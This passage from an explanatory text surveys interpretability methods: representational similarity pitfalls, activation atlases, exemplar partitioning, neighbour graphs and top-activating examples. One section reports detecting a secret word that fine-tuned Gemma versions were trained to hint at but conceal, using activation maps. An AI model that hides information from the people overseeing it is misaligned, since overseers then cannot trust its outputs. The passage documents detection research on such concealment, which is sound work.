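| A and B | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| A and D | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The measured distances have a correlation of 0.98 with the language column and −0.38 with the topic column, so language explains them far better.

The topic hypothesis has a negative score because its predictions have a correlation of −0.5 with those of the language hypothesis. If the vectors encoded language perfectly and topic not at all, the topic hypothesis would score −0.5. Its actual score is slightly higher because topic has a small effect. Pairs that differ in both respects are 0.95 apart on average, compared with 0.85 for pairs that share only a topic and 0.25 for pairs that share only a language. Despite the negative score, sharing a topic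 therefore reduces the distance by 0.1, while sharing a language reduces it by 0.7.

Four texts are enough to show the calculation but too few to establish anything. There are only three ways to divide four texts into two pairs, so even if the distances had nothing to do with language, the division by language would fit them best one time in three. A real study needs many more inputs. A hundred texts give 4,950 distances, and we can shuffle the language labels thousands of times to see how often they fit the distances as well as the real labels do. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini tested their results with this kind of randomisation.

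### Properties that occur together

A more serious weakness is that two properties get the same score if they always occur together in the sample, even if the vectors encode only one of them. If both French texts come from newspapers and both English texts from internet forums, the hypothesis that the vectors encode where a text was published makes the same six predictions as the language hypothesis, so it also scores 0.98. Shuffling the labels can't reveal the problem, and neither can adding more French newspaper articles and English forum posts.

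Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained one image network normally to sort photographs into ten categories. For a second network, they added a single coloured pixel to every photograph, in a position set by its category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between the categories in the first network. For example, if the first network's vectors for cats and dogs were close together, the cat pixel and the dog pixel were too.

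The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly with it and little better than chance without it. Even so, on photographs with the pixel, the distances in the two networks matched about as well as those in two normally trained networks. The match was much weaker when the pixels' positions did not mirror the first network's distances. In another experiment, a network that relied on a small white patch matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

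A property can line up closely with the real one without anyone arranging it, because real properties often group things in the same hierarchy. Cats resemble dogs in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes in all three, so a system that uses only texture can have much the same distances as one that uses only shape. Dujmović and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which they placed the pixels using only a hierarchy, without any measured distances. They put the pixels for living things near each other, and within that group put the pixels for faces near each other and the pixels for bodies near each other. A network trained on these images matched human brain scans as well as one trained on ordinary photographs.

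These experiments show that a high score can come from the wrong property, but not that it did in any particular published study. Dujmović and colleagues say that would be difficult to find out. They view the method more favourably when it compares clearly stated hypotheses, as in the example with the four texts, than when it compares two complex systems whose relevant properties nobody has listed.

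### Varying the properties independently

We can fix this by choosing inputs in which the properties don't always occur together. The four texts already separate language from topic, because each language occurs with each topic. If we had used only French texts about sport and English texts about law, the two hypotheses would have made the same predictions, and no calculation could have told them apart. To rule out the place of publication, we would add French forum posts and English newspaper articles.

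*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports a larger experiment of this kind. The researchers varied how branchy and how leafy a pictured tree was, with five levels of each, and used all 25 combinations in each of two tasks, for a total of 50 conditions. They compared the distances in people's brain scans with seven sets of predictions, including one based only on branches and one based only on leaves. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparisons between image networks and brains also need to manipulate images in this way.

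We can only vary the properties we have thought of, and a photograph has too many to control them all. Artificial inputs let us control a few, but they may not represent what the network normally receives. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) therefore recommends using both natural and controlled inputs, and checking the result on kinds of input not used in the original analysis. Distances between vectors also tend to reflect simple features more than complicated ones.

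### The same information at different distances

Two networks can also encode the same information but have different distances between their activation vectors. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that together represent an angle, which we can treat as a compass direction. Each neuron has a preferred direction and responds to inputs less than 90 degrees from it, more strongly the closer they are. If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, an input of exactly north activates only the north neuron and an input of exactly east activates only the east neuron, so the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.

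If all four preferences are turned by 45 degrees, to north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west, then north and east each activate two neurons and share the north-east one. The cosine similarity of their activation vectors is now 0.5. Both arrangements carry the same information, because a later layer with suitable weights can recover the exact direction from either set of neurons. They are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike.

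Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained on images. They also showed that the distances between a network's vectors can drift with continued training, so a change in these distances doesn't necessarily mean that the network has begun to encode something new.

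## How are millions of activation vectors compared at once?

To survey everything a layer represents, researchers record its activation vectors for a large and varied set of inputs, group similar vectors, and work out what the inputs in each group have in common. They then have hundreds or thousands of groups to examine instead of millions of vectors. Some groups may be ones that nobody would have thought to look for, whereas looking up a vector's neighbours helps only if researchers already know which vector to choose.

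### The activation atlas

An early map of this kind is the activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They mapped InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, one layer at a time:

1. Run a million photographs through the network. The network computes a separate vector for each patch of a photograph, so pick one patch at random and keep its vector.
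2. Flatten the vectors, which can have 512 numbers each, to two dimensions. Programs such as UMAP do this while trying to keep neighbouring vectors next to each other.
3. Draw a grid over the flat map and average the original vectors in each cell.
4. Draw an image for each average, by adjusting the pixels of a picture step by step until the vector it produces points in nearly the same direction.

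They also labelled each cell with the category that its vectors most supported.

At a middle layer, the images in one corner look like animal heads. The images below them look like fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own areas. Maps of different layers show how the network combines simpler things. Sand and water are separate at the middle layer, where both support the category "sandbar". In the last layer, they appear together in one image.

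The atlas also revealed a mistake the network makes. When the researchers compared the cells that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", one of the shark images looked like white teeth and a pink mouth, but its vectors also strongly supported "baseball". The network seemed to use the same detector for a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a ball. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and about two in five photographs switched to the intended category.

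Averaging can hide what is in a cell. If half of the vectors in a cell are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), a direction that none of the inputs produced. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features in this way. Smaller cells help, but flattening 512 dimensions to two also puts some vectors side by side that were far apart. The flat map shows a smooth path from a single piece of fruit to a pile of it, but the researchers say they don't know what this path looks like in the original space. They also tried grouping the vectors in the original space but judged the resulting images worse.

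Another limitation is that two atlases can't be compared, because similar features end up in different places each time.

### Exemplar partitioning

Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning groups vectors in the original space and draws no images. It divides the space into regions, each built around an exemplar, which is a vector that the model actually produced on a known input. The algorithm has one main setting, a percentile:

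1. From a sample of vectors, calculate the centre to subtract. Subtract it from every vector and scale the result to length 1.
2. Measure the cosine distances between pairs of vectors in the sample, and set the threshold at the chosen percentile. With the 1st percentile, two vectors count as close only if they are closer than about 99% of pairs.
3. Run a large body of text through the model. If a new vector is within the threshold of an exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region.
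4. Stop when a whole batch, usually of 16,384 vectors, adds no new region.

Suppose that the centre is (10, 0), the threshold is 0.1, and six vectors arrive in the order shown.

| Vector | Minus the centre | Scaled to length 1 | Distance to each exemplar so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (13, 4) | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) | none yet | founds region A |
| 2: (14, 3) | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) | A 0.04 | joins A |
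| 3: (10, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) | A 1.80 | founds region B |
| 4: (22, 5) | (12, 5) | (0.92, 0.38) | A 0.14, B 1.38 | founds region C |
| 5: (15, −12) | (5, −12) | (0.38, −0.92) | A 1.51, B 0.08, C 1.00 | joins B |
| 6: (18, 6) | (8, 6) | (0.80, 0.60) | A 0.04, B 1.60, C 0.03 | joins C |

If the next batch contained the same six vectors, it would add no region and the algorithm would stop. Six of the 15 distances between these vectors are below 0.1, so the threshold is at roughly the 40th percentile. Rumbelow mostly used percentiles between 0.5 and 12.

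Vectors 2 and 6 are identical after scaling, but they joined different regions because C did not exist when vector 2 arrived. The finished map places both in C's region, since it assigns every vector to its nearest exemplar. The order of arrival still affects the map. If vector 2 had come first, vectors 1, 4 and 6 would all have joined its region, and there would be two regions instead of three.

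Each region is centred on a fixed exemplar, which ties it to a particular piece of text that people can read. Rumbelow found that letting the centre move to the average of the region's members as they arrived often produced a few enormous regions that absorbed most of the vectors. Keeping the centre fixed avoids this problem. The algorithm records the average of each region's members, but doesn't use it to decide which vectors join.

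### Testing the regions on 500 concepts

To test whether the regions correspond to anything meaningful, Rumbelow used a benchmark from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It has 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions. Each concept comes with 72 short texts that contain it and 72 that don't, plus a separate test set with 36 of each. A detector scores every text, and the score should be higher if the concept is present.

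The benchmark measures this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. If two texts with the concept score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without it score 0.7 and 0.2, the text with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

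Rumbelow built a map of 5,796 regions from layer 20 of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. A text's score for a region was the highest cosine similarity between the region's average vector and any of the text's token vectors. For each concept, Rumbelow calculated the AUROC of every region on the 144 labelled texts, kept the best region, and tested only that one on the new texts. The table gives the mean AUROC over all 500 concepts.

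| Method | What it uses the labels for | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | fitting a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar partitioning | choosing one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Word counts, without activations | fitting a classifier | 0.931 |
| Sparse autoencoder | choosing one of about 16,000 directions | 0.911 |
| Sparse autoencoder | nothing (uses the direction whose description supplied the concept) | 0.755 |

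The regions did slightly better than the sparse autoencoder under the same selection rule, and nearly as well as probes, which are directions fitted to the labelled texts. Building the map took 3.6 million tokens, about a thousandth of the 4 billion used to train the autoencoder. The result depends on using the regions' averages, since the same map scored only 0.832 with the exemplars instead.

The algorithm built the map without labels, but Rumbelow needed them to find the right region. Without labels, someone would have to work out which of the 5,796 regions, if any, is about debugging. In a forum comment on the method, Riya Tyagi pointed out that choosing the best region for each concept shows only that one good region exists, not what the others are like.

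The test may also be fairly easy. Counting words was enough to score 0.931, so most of these concepts have a recognisable vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to write the texts that contain a concept, but used the model under study to write the ordinary texts that don't. A detector could therefore raise its score by telling the two models' writing apart.

### Which regions depend on the order of the data?

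Rumbelow measured the effect of order by building five maps from the same data in different orders, at each of three thresholds. The next step was to pair up the regions of every two maps and calculate the cosine similarity between the averages of each pair. Regions with many tightly grouped members were the most likely to reappear. To predict this from a single map, Rumbelow gives each region the score

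D = log₁₀(n × c²)

where n is the number of members and c is the length of the average of their scaled vectors. If all the members point the same way, c is 1, and it falls as they spread out. A region with 100 members and a c of 0.9 counts as if it had 81 members, while one with 100 members and a c of 0.3 counts as if it had only 9.

The fifth of regions with the highest scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts in the other maps, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest fifth. Even the more stable regions therefore shift noticeably between maps, but researchers can use the score to set aside the least reliable regions before interpreting any.

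### Finding a word that a model hides

Every exemplar comes from a known input, so we can run the same inputs through two models and compare the positions of their vectors, which isn't possible with an atlas. Rumbelow did this with 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B. Other researchers had trained each version to give clues about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.

For each version, Rumbelow collected 500 transcripts of the guessing game and built a map from the vectors at two formatting tokens that open each of the model's replies. Rumbelow then ran the original model, which had no secret, on the same transcripts and looked for regions that contained vectors from the altered model only. The two tokens come after the user prompts, which were the same for both models, and before the generated hints, so such a region reflects a difference between the models, not their inputs. To label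 a region, Rumbelow ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its embedding matched the region's average vector.

In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four tokens. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". The method failed for the remaining two, "rock" and "salt".

Rumbelow's result of 19 out of 21 would be harder to match without knowing the secret, because each version can have several candidate regions, and Rumbelow chose which one to report after checking which matched the known word. If you look only at the two regions with the largest excess of vectors from the altered model, the secret is among the top four tokens in 13 versions. For "chair", the region with the largest excess is about "Sure" and "OK".

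Rumbelow also compared models before and after training to follow instructions, using 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless requests. Before this training, between 2% and 23% of the harmful requests to Gemma 2 2B fell into regions with no harmless ones, depending on the layer. After it, 99% fell into such regions at the best layer. When the requests were grouped by wording into about as many clusters, only 27% of the harmful ones were in clusters with no harmless requests, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the separation.

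### Nearest-neighbour graphs

We can also link each input to its nearest neighbours, instead of measuring its distance to exemplars, and then look for groups of linked inputs. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses this method in a system where language models search for features and test explanations of them. The system links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, then uses the Leiden algorithm to look for sets of prompts with many links among themselves and few to the rest.

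They compared this with k-means, a standard method that starts with a fixed number of centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps. K-means works best when the groups are compact and round. A graph can also identify long or curved groups, because chains of neighbours connect their ends.

The test used 10,000 prompts, 500 in each of 20 languages. Each vector listed sparse autoencoder feature strengths at the first layer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured how well the groups matched the languages with the adjusted Rand index, which checks every pair of prompts to see whether those in the same language share a group and those in different languages don't. Random groups score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The graph's groups scored 0.315, compared with 0.118 for k-means.

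This is a clear advantage on one dataset, but neither score is high. The graph did far worse on a smaller dataset with 200 prompts in each of 17 languages. It scored between 0.016 and 0.031 across 18 settings and split the prompts into at least 185 groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data. They don't report a k-means score for that dataset, so we can't tell whether the graph still did better.

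The system then looks for directions or neurons that are more active in one labelled group of prompts than in the others. In a small model of Python code, it rediscovered two of four neurons that other researchers had found by hand. One of the neurons it missed responds to single and double quotation marks alike, but the prompts were grouped by type of quotation mark. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies the Leiden algorithm to the neurons themselves, linking those that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions.

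### Regions and sums of features

The main objection to all these maps is that they put each vector in one group, although a vector usually mixes many features. In Tyagi's example, one region holds inputs that combine happiness, yellow and sunshine, and another holds inputs that combine happiness with delicious food. Both regions would separate happy inputs from sad ones, but neither would contain all the happy inputs, so the map would have no region for happiness.

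Rumbelow replied that the model may have two representations of happiness, in which case a method that allows only one would make the model look simpler than it is. Nobody knows the correct features of a large model, so Rumbelow thinks good tests should intervene on the model. Rumbelow describes the results of such tests so far as interesting but inconclusive.

The reply is reasonable, but the method would also split a concept that the model represents only once. Rumbelow's paper explains why. Suppose the vector at a colour word has a strong feature for the colour, a weaker one for the language of the sentence, and a still weaker one for the word's grammatical role. A coarse map has one region per colour. A finer map splits each region by language, and a still finer one splits them again by role. With ten colours, five languages and four roles, the finest map has 200 regions, none of which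 stands for French in general. Describing each vector as a sum of features takes only 19 directions, one for each colour, language and role.

A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows the same pattern. The prompts named two colours, as in "40 (blue) red". The map had three regions with a loose threshold, one for each final colour, and six with a tighter threshold, one for each ordered pair. No region ever contained all the prompts with yellow in brackets.

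Sums and regions are related. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder generalises k-means. If each vector can use only one direction, always at the same strength, finding the best directions is the same problem as finding the best k-means centres.

There is also a middle way, in which a vector is described by a region plus its position inside that region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, write each vector as

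x ≈ μ + a₁w₁ + … + a₁₀w₁₀

Here μ is the centre of the region, and w₁ to w₁₀ are directions that apply only within it. One region in Llama 3.1 8B is for the word "National", and its directions separate uses such as the National Register, national sports leagues and national committees.

Shafran and colleagues also provide evidence that concepts spread over several regions. They used a language model to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours, and 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour. Happiness and surprise, for example, had their own regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Someone who studies a single region may therefore see only part of a concept, though this doesn't settle whether the model has one representation of emotion or several.

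They also tested how much is lost if we know only a vector's region. They changed one variable inside Gemma 2 2B by altering its vectors, then checked whether the output changed as it should. For the continent that a city belongs to, the regions' centres alone worked as well as the full description, at 86%. For the variable that tracks which multiple-choice option is correct, accuracy fell from 80% to 39%, so a map that records only regions mostly misses this variable even though the model uses it.

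Repeating the neighbour search is another way to recover several features from one vector. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a language model access to 26 million stored vectors and the texts they came from. The model looks up the query's neighbours, guesses what they have in common, and averages some of them to estimate the direction of that feature. It then removes this direction from the query and searches again.

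In the two-dimensional example, h = (3, 4) = 4.8u + 1.4v. Most of h comes from u, so the first search would mainly find inputs about a structure. Subtracting 4.8u leaves 1.4v, or (−0.84, 1.12), and the next search finds inputs in the past tense. The system accepts a feature only if its theme disappears from the new neighbours.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the system by averaging the vectors of a passage and asking for the passage's five main concepts. According to a language model judge, the system's answers covered the main concepts better than a sparse autoencoder's answers did. The system at first did badly on summaries of US Congressional bills because the stored texts included few legal documents. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this without retraining.

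## What do the inputs that activate a direction most strongly show?

Researchers usually study a neuron or another fixed direction by looking for the inputs that activate it most strongly. This is easy, and they nearly always find a pattern, even when the direction means nothing in particular. Neighbour searches differ in that they start from an activation vector that some input produced.

### Ranking a corpus along one direction

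1. Run a large corpus of text or images through the network and record the activation vectors at the layer the direction belongs to.
2. Calculate each vector's projection onto the direction. For a neuron, this is simply its activation.
3. Sort the inputs by this score and read the ones at the top, often the first ten. In a language model every token has its own score, so we read the text around the highest-scoring tokens.
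4. Name what they have in common.

Researchers call the inputs that activate a direction most strongly its top-activating examples. These can be very different from an input's neighbours. In our two-dimensional example, the direction u = (0.8, 0.6) stands for "is about a structure". The vector (3, 4) has a projection of 4.8 onto u, and the vector (10, −5) has a projection of 5, so the two inputs would be next to each other in the ranking. But the cosine similarity of their vectors is only 0.18, so neither would be among the other's neighbours.

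The inputs that activate a direction most strongly can differ in everything except one property, which makes that property easier to spot. Neighbours of a whole vector resemble it in all its strong features at once, so we have to work out which of these matter. However, every direction has a top ten, whereas a preimage has a distance limit and so may contain nothing but the query. Projections also grow with the length of the vector, so a few inputs with unusually long vectors can reach the top of many rankings.

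### One kind of input can crowd out the others

A neuron can respond to several kinds of input that look nothing alike. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call such neurons multifaceted. In the variant of AlexNet they studied, an image network trained on 1,000 categories, the output neuron for "grocery store" responds to rows of fruit and vegetables, to a scene with a cashier, and to the front of a shop seen from the car park. If shop fronts activate the neuron a little more strongly than the other scenes, the ten inputs that activate it most may all be shop fronts, and we would describe the neuron too narrowly if we looked only at those.

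The remedy is to collect many more examples and sort them into groups before looking at any. For each neuron they studied in the middle of the network, Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most. They then reduced the images' whole activation vectors at the same layer to two dimensions and used k-means to divide the images into ten groups. This combines the two kinds of search by using one direction to select the images and the whole vectors to group them.

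The researchers then drew a synthetic image for each group. The results suggest that neurons in every layer are multifaceted, especially those in later layers. The network classified two of the images drawn for the grocery store neuron as "custard apple" and "fig", which makes sense because many training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit. The number of groups is not evidence that a neuron is multifaceted, because k-means returns ten groups whenever it is set to produce ten, so we still have to check whether neighbouring groups differ.

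### The pattern changes with the corpus

Even when the top inputs share a consistent pattern, that pattern may describe the corpus more than the direction. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of a song, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton, which suggested that the neuron represented song titles. In Wikipedia passages, however, its top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a band signing a contract. In a collection of novels, the top sentences had characters taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie or a business card.

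To find out how common this is, they used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the novels and two selections from Wikipedia. They took one vector per sentence, at a marker token that BERT places before the text. Then they showed annotators sets of ten sentences from one corpus and asked whether the ten had anything in common. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and they knew the corpus but not the kind of set.

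| Ten sentences shown | Both found a pattern | They disagreed | Neither found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly do resemble each other. When annotators found a pattern in them, it covered nearly seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five for random sentences. But the patterns differed between corpora, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

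Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a small part of the language. Sentences from the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore in a different region for each corpus.

This explains why the patterns differ. The researchers think there are patterns at all because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to come from some cluster, so they will be alike even if the direction itself means nothing. To test this, the researchers compared how close the top sentences were to each other with how close they were to their nearest neighbours. The two overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than when they hadn't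 (0.010). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both values are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is rather weak support for their conclusion that the patterns come mainly from such clusters.

Annotators also see patterns that aren't there. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets and another reported 40 in 25.

A few unusual sentences also make the top inputs harder to interpret. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But leaving out the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not remove the illusion.

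Some directions keep a meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four corpora into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, from one fifth to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs in a single corpus, and for less than one pair in ten million in all four. They found one for 23% to 30% of pairs in a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four. The words with the most such trends were common ones, such as "can", "is" and "that".

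The remedy is to examine several corpora separately and keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. Pooling the corpora and reading a single top ten can hide disagreements between them. When the researchers compared the top-ten activations of two corpora for the same neuron, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so a pooled top ten would have shown only one corpus's pattern.

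We can conclude less about neurons from these results than it seems, because the "neurons" here are coordinates of BERT's output vector, not neurons inside an MLP. Nothing in the residual stream distinguishes one coordinate from the others, so we would expect coordinates to do no better than random directions.

### Random directions as a control

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the same thing for image networks. They compared the test images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest on random directions. They did this in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, which was trained on photographs. In both, the images for a random direction seemed to belong together as much as those for a neuron. For example, the top digits for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the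 lower left. The researchers concluded that a layer's meaning lies in the whole activation space and not in its individual neurons.

Their evidence was a few rows of images, with no blind comparison and no measurement. Other researchers later measured the match and found instead that neurons in image networks match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do, a finding cited in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). Neurons still aren't necessarily the best directions to look at. According to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, explanations of AlexNet that use principal components are more complete and easier to understand than those that use neurons.

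A small example shows how a direction that mixes two things can look as if it had one meaning. Suppose that d₁ stands for dogs and d₂ for printed text, that the two are at right angles, and that each photograph has only one of them, with a strength of up to 10. We pick the direction

r = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂

The strongest dog photograph scores 8 and the strongest photograph of text scores 6. If ten photographs have a dog strength above 7.5, they all score more than 6, so the top ten photographs all contain dogs. We would then call r a dog direction, although it responds to text almost as strongly.

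We should therefore run the same procedure on random directions, without telling the person reading the examples which ones came from the neuron. A pattern is evidence about a particular neuron only if it is clearer or more consistent than the patterns from random directions.

### Weak activations

In the example with dogs and text, we would have found the text by reading further down the ranking. Automated pipelines often take most of their examples from the top of the range and some from lower down, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

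Inputs that activate a direction weakly may or may not be related to those that activate it strongly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives two examples where they are related. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

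How far down we need to read depends on whether the network uses its weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLPs are divided into many parts, called experts, and only a few of them run on each token. On every token, the researchers set to zero the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts that ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is among its highest or lowest 3%. If that were true of every model, we could mostly ignore weak activations.

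*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error each time. The Qwen model had needed 7.8% of its neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, a family of models without experts, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. Even in the largest, the average neuron is needed on about a fifth of all tokens, and the ten inputs that activate it most strongly show almost none of these.

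The lowest-scoring inputs matter too, because in many current models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron can be strongly active in either direction. Its activation is the product of a gate, which is close to zero when the neuron is off, and a second number, which can be positive or negative. Positive and negative activations may occur on completely different inputs, so Cammarata counts them separately, as the neuron's two poles. Someone who reads only the highest-scoring inputs will miss the negative pole.

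### What a direction does to the output

All these remedies better describe which inputs activate a direction, but they don't tell us what the network does with it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* cites a study in which removing neurons that respond to a single category reduced an image network's overall accuracy no more than removing other neurons. So a clear pattern in the examples is not evidence that the neuron matters.

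Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a direction by its effects instead, in two ways. The simpler one uses the last step of a language model, which multiplies the final residual stream vector by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. We can put the direction itself through this step:

w = W · LayerNorm(d)

Here d is the direction, W is the matrix, LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before the last step, and w contains one score per token. The tokens with the highest scores are those the direction promotes most. This method takes a single matrix multiplication and no corpus, but it ignores what later layers do with the direction. The other method accounts for later layers by running the model on 32 short random texts, setting the direction to a high value, and recording which tokens gain the most.

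One of their examples shows why we need to look at both the inputs that activate a direction and its effect on the model's output. The direction is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither description is right by itself, but together they suggest that the direction promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars.

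The researchers tested descriptions of several thousand directions and neurons in two ways. In the first test, a language model used the description to write sentences that should activate the direction. In the second, another language model used the description to pick which of three sets of texts the model under study had written while the direction was amplified, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on top-activating examples passed the first test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the vocabulary method and 74% for amplification. For sparse autoencoder directions in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the order was reversed on the second test, with 49% for top-activating examples, 57% for the vocabulary method and 55% for amplification. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

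A direction's effects on the model's output can also help find inputs that activate it when the corpus seems to contain none. Sparse autoencoders often have such directions, which are called "dead". Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that dead directions promote to find inputs that activate some of them, so those directions had only seemed dead because the corpus lacked the right text.

### A neuron that writes "John"

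*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) applies the same idea to the old complaint that neurons respond to unrelated things. It describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron. But the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

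Shone and Dunlap explain in *Part 2* of the study that an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector. They read that vector with a tool called the J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages this effect over many token positions. They also report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so individual readings can be wrong. Shone and Dunlap checked their conclusions by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

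Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. A neuron that is active in fifty unrelated contexts doesn't count towards this figure if it adds only one concept each time. Because its output vector is fixed, it can't add one concept for hackers and another for evangelists, except by changing sign. But if networks packed concepts into neurons arbitrarily, we would expect many output vectors to contain two concepts, so that the neuron added an unwanted one whenever it added the other. Shone and Dunlap rarely found this.

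They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap applied this by choosing neurons based on both their inputs and their outputs. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did. These results would be hard to explain if most of the descriptions were wrong.

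### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

Superposition is still the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, and several kinds of evidence support it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) built small networks in which the researchers could fully explain why polysemantic neurons develop. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, while the median neuron in the same model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

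The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but a polysemantic neuron is not proof of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can also be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. For example, two features in two dimensions could have the directions u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (−0.6, 0.8). These directions don't overlap, so the features are not in superposition, but both coordinates respond to both features.

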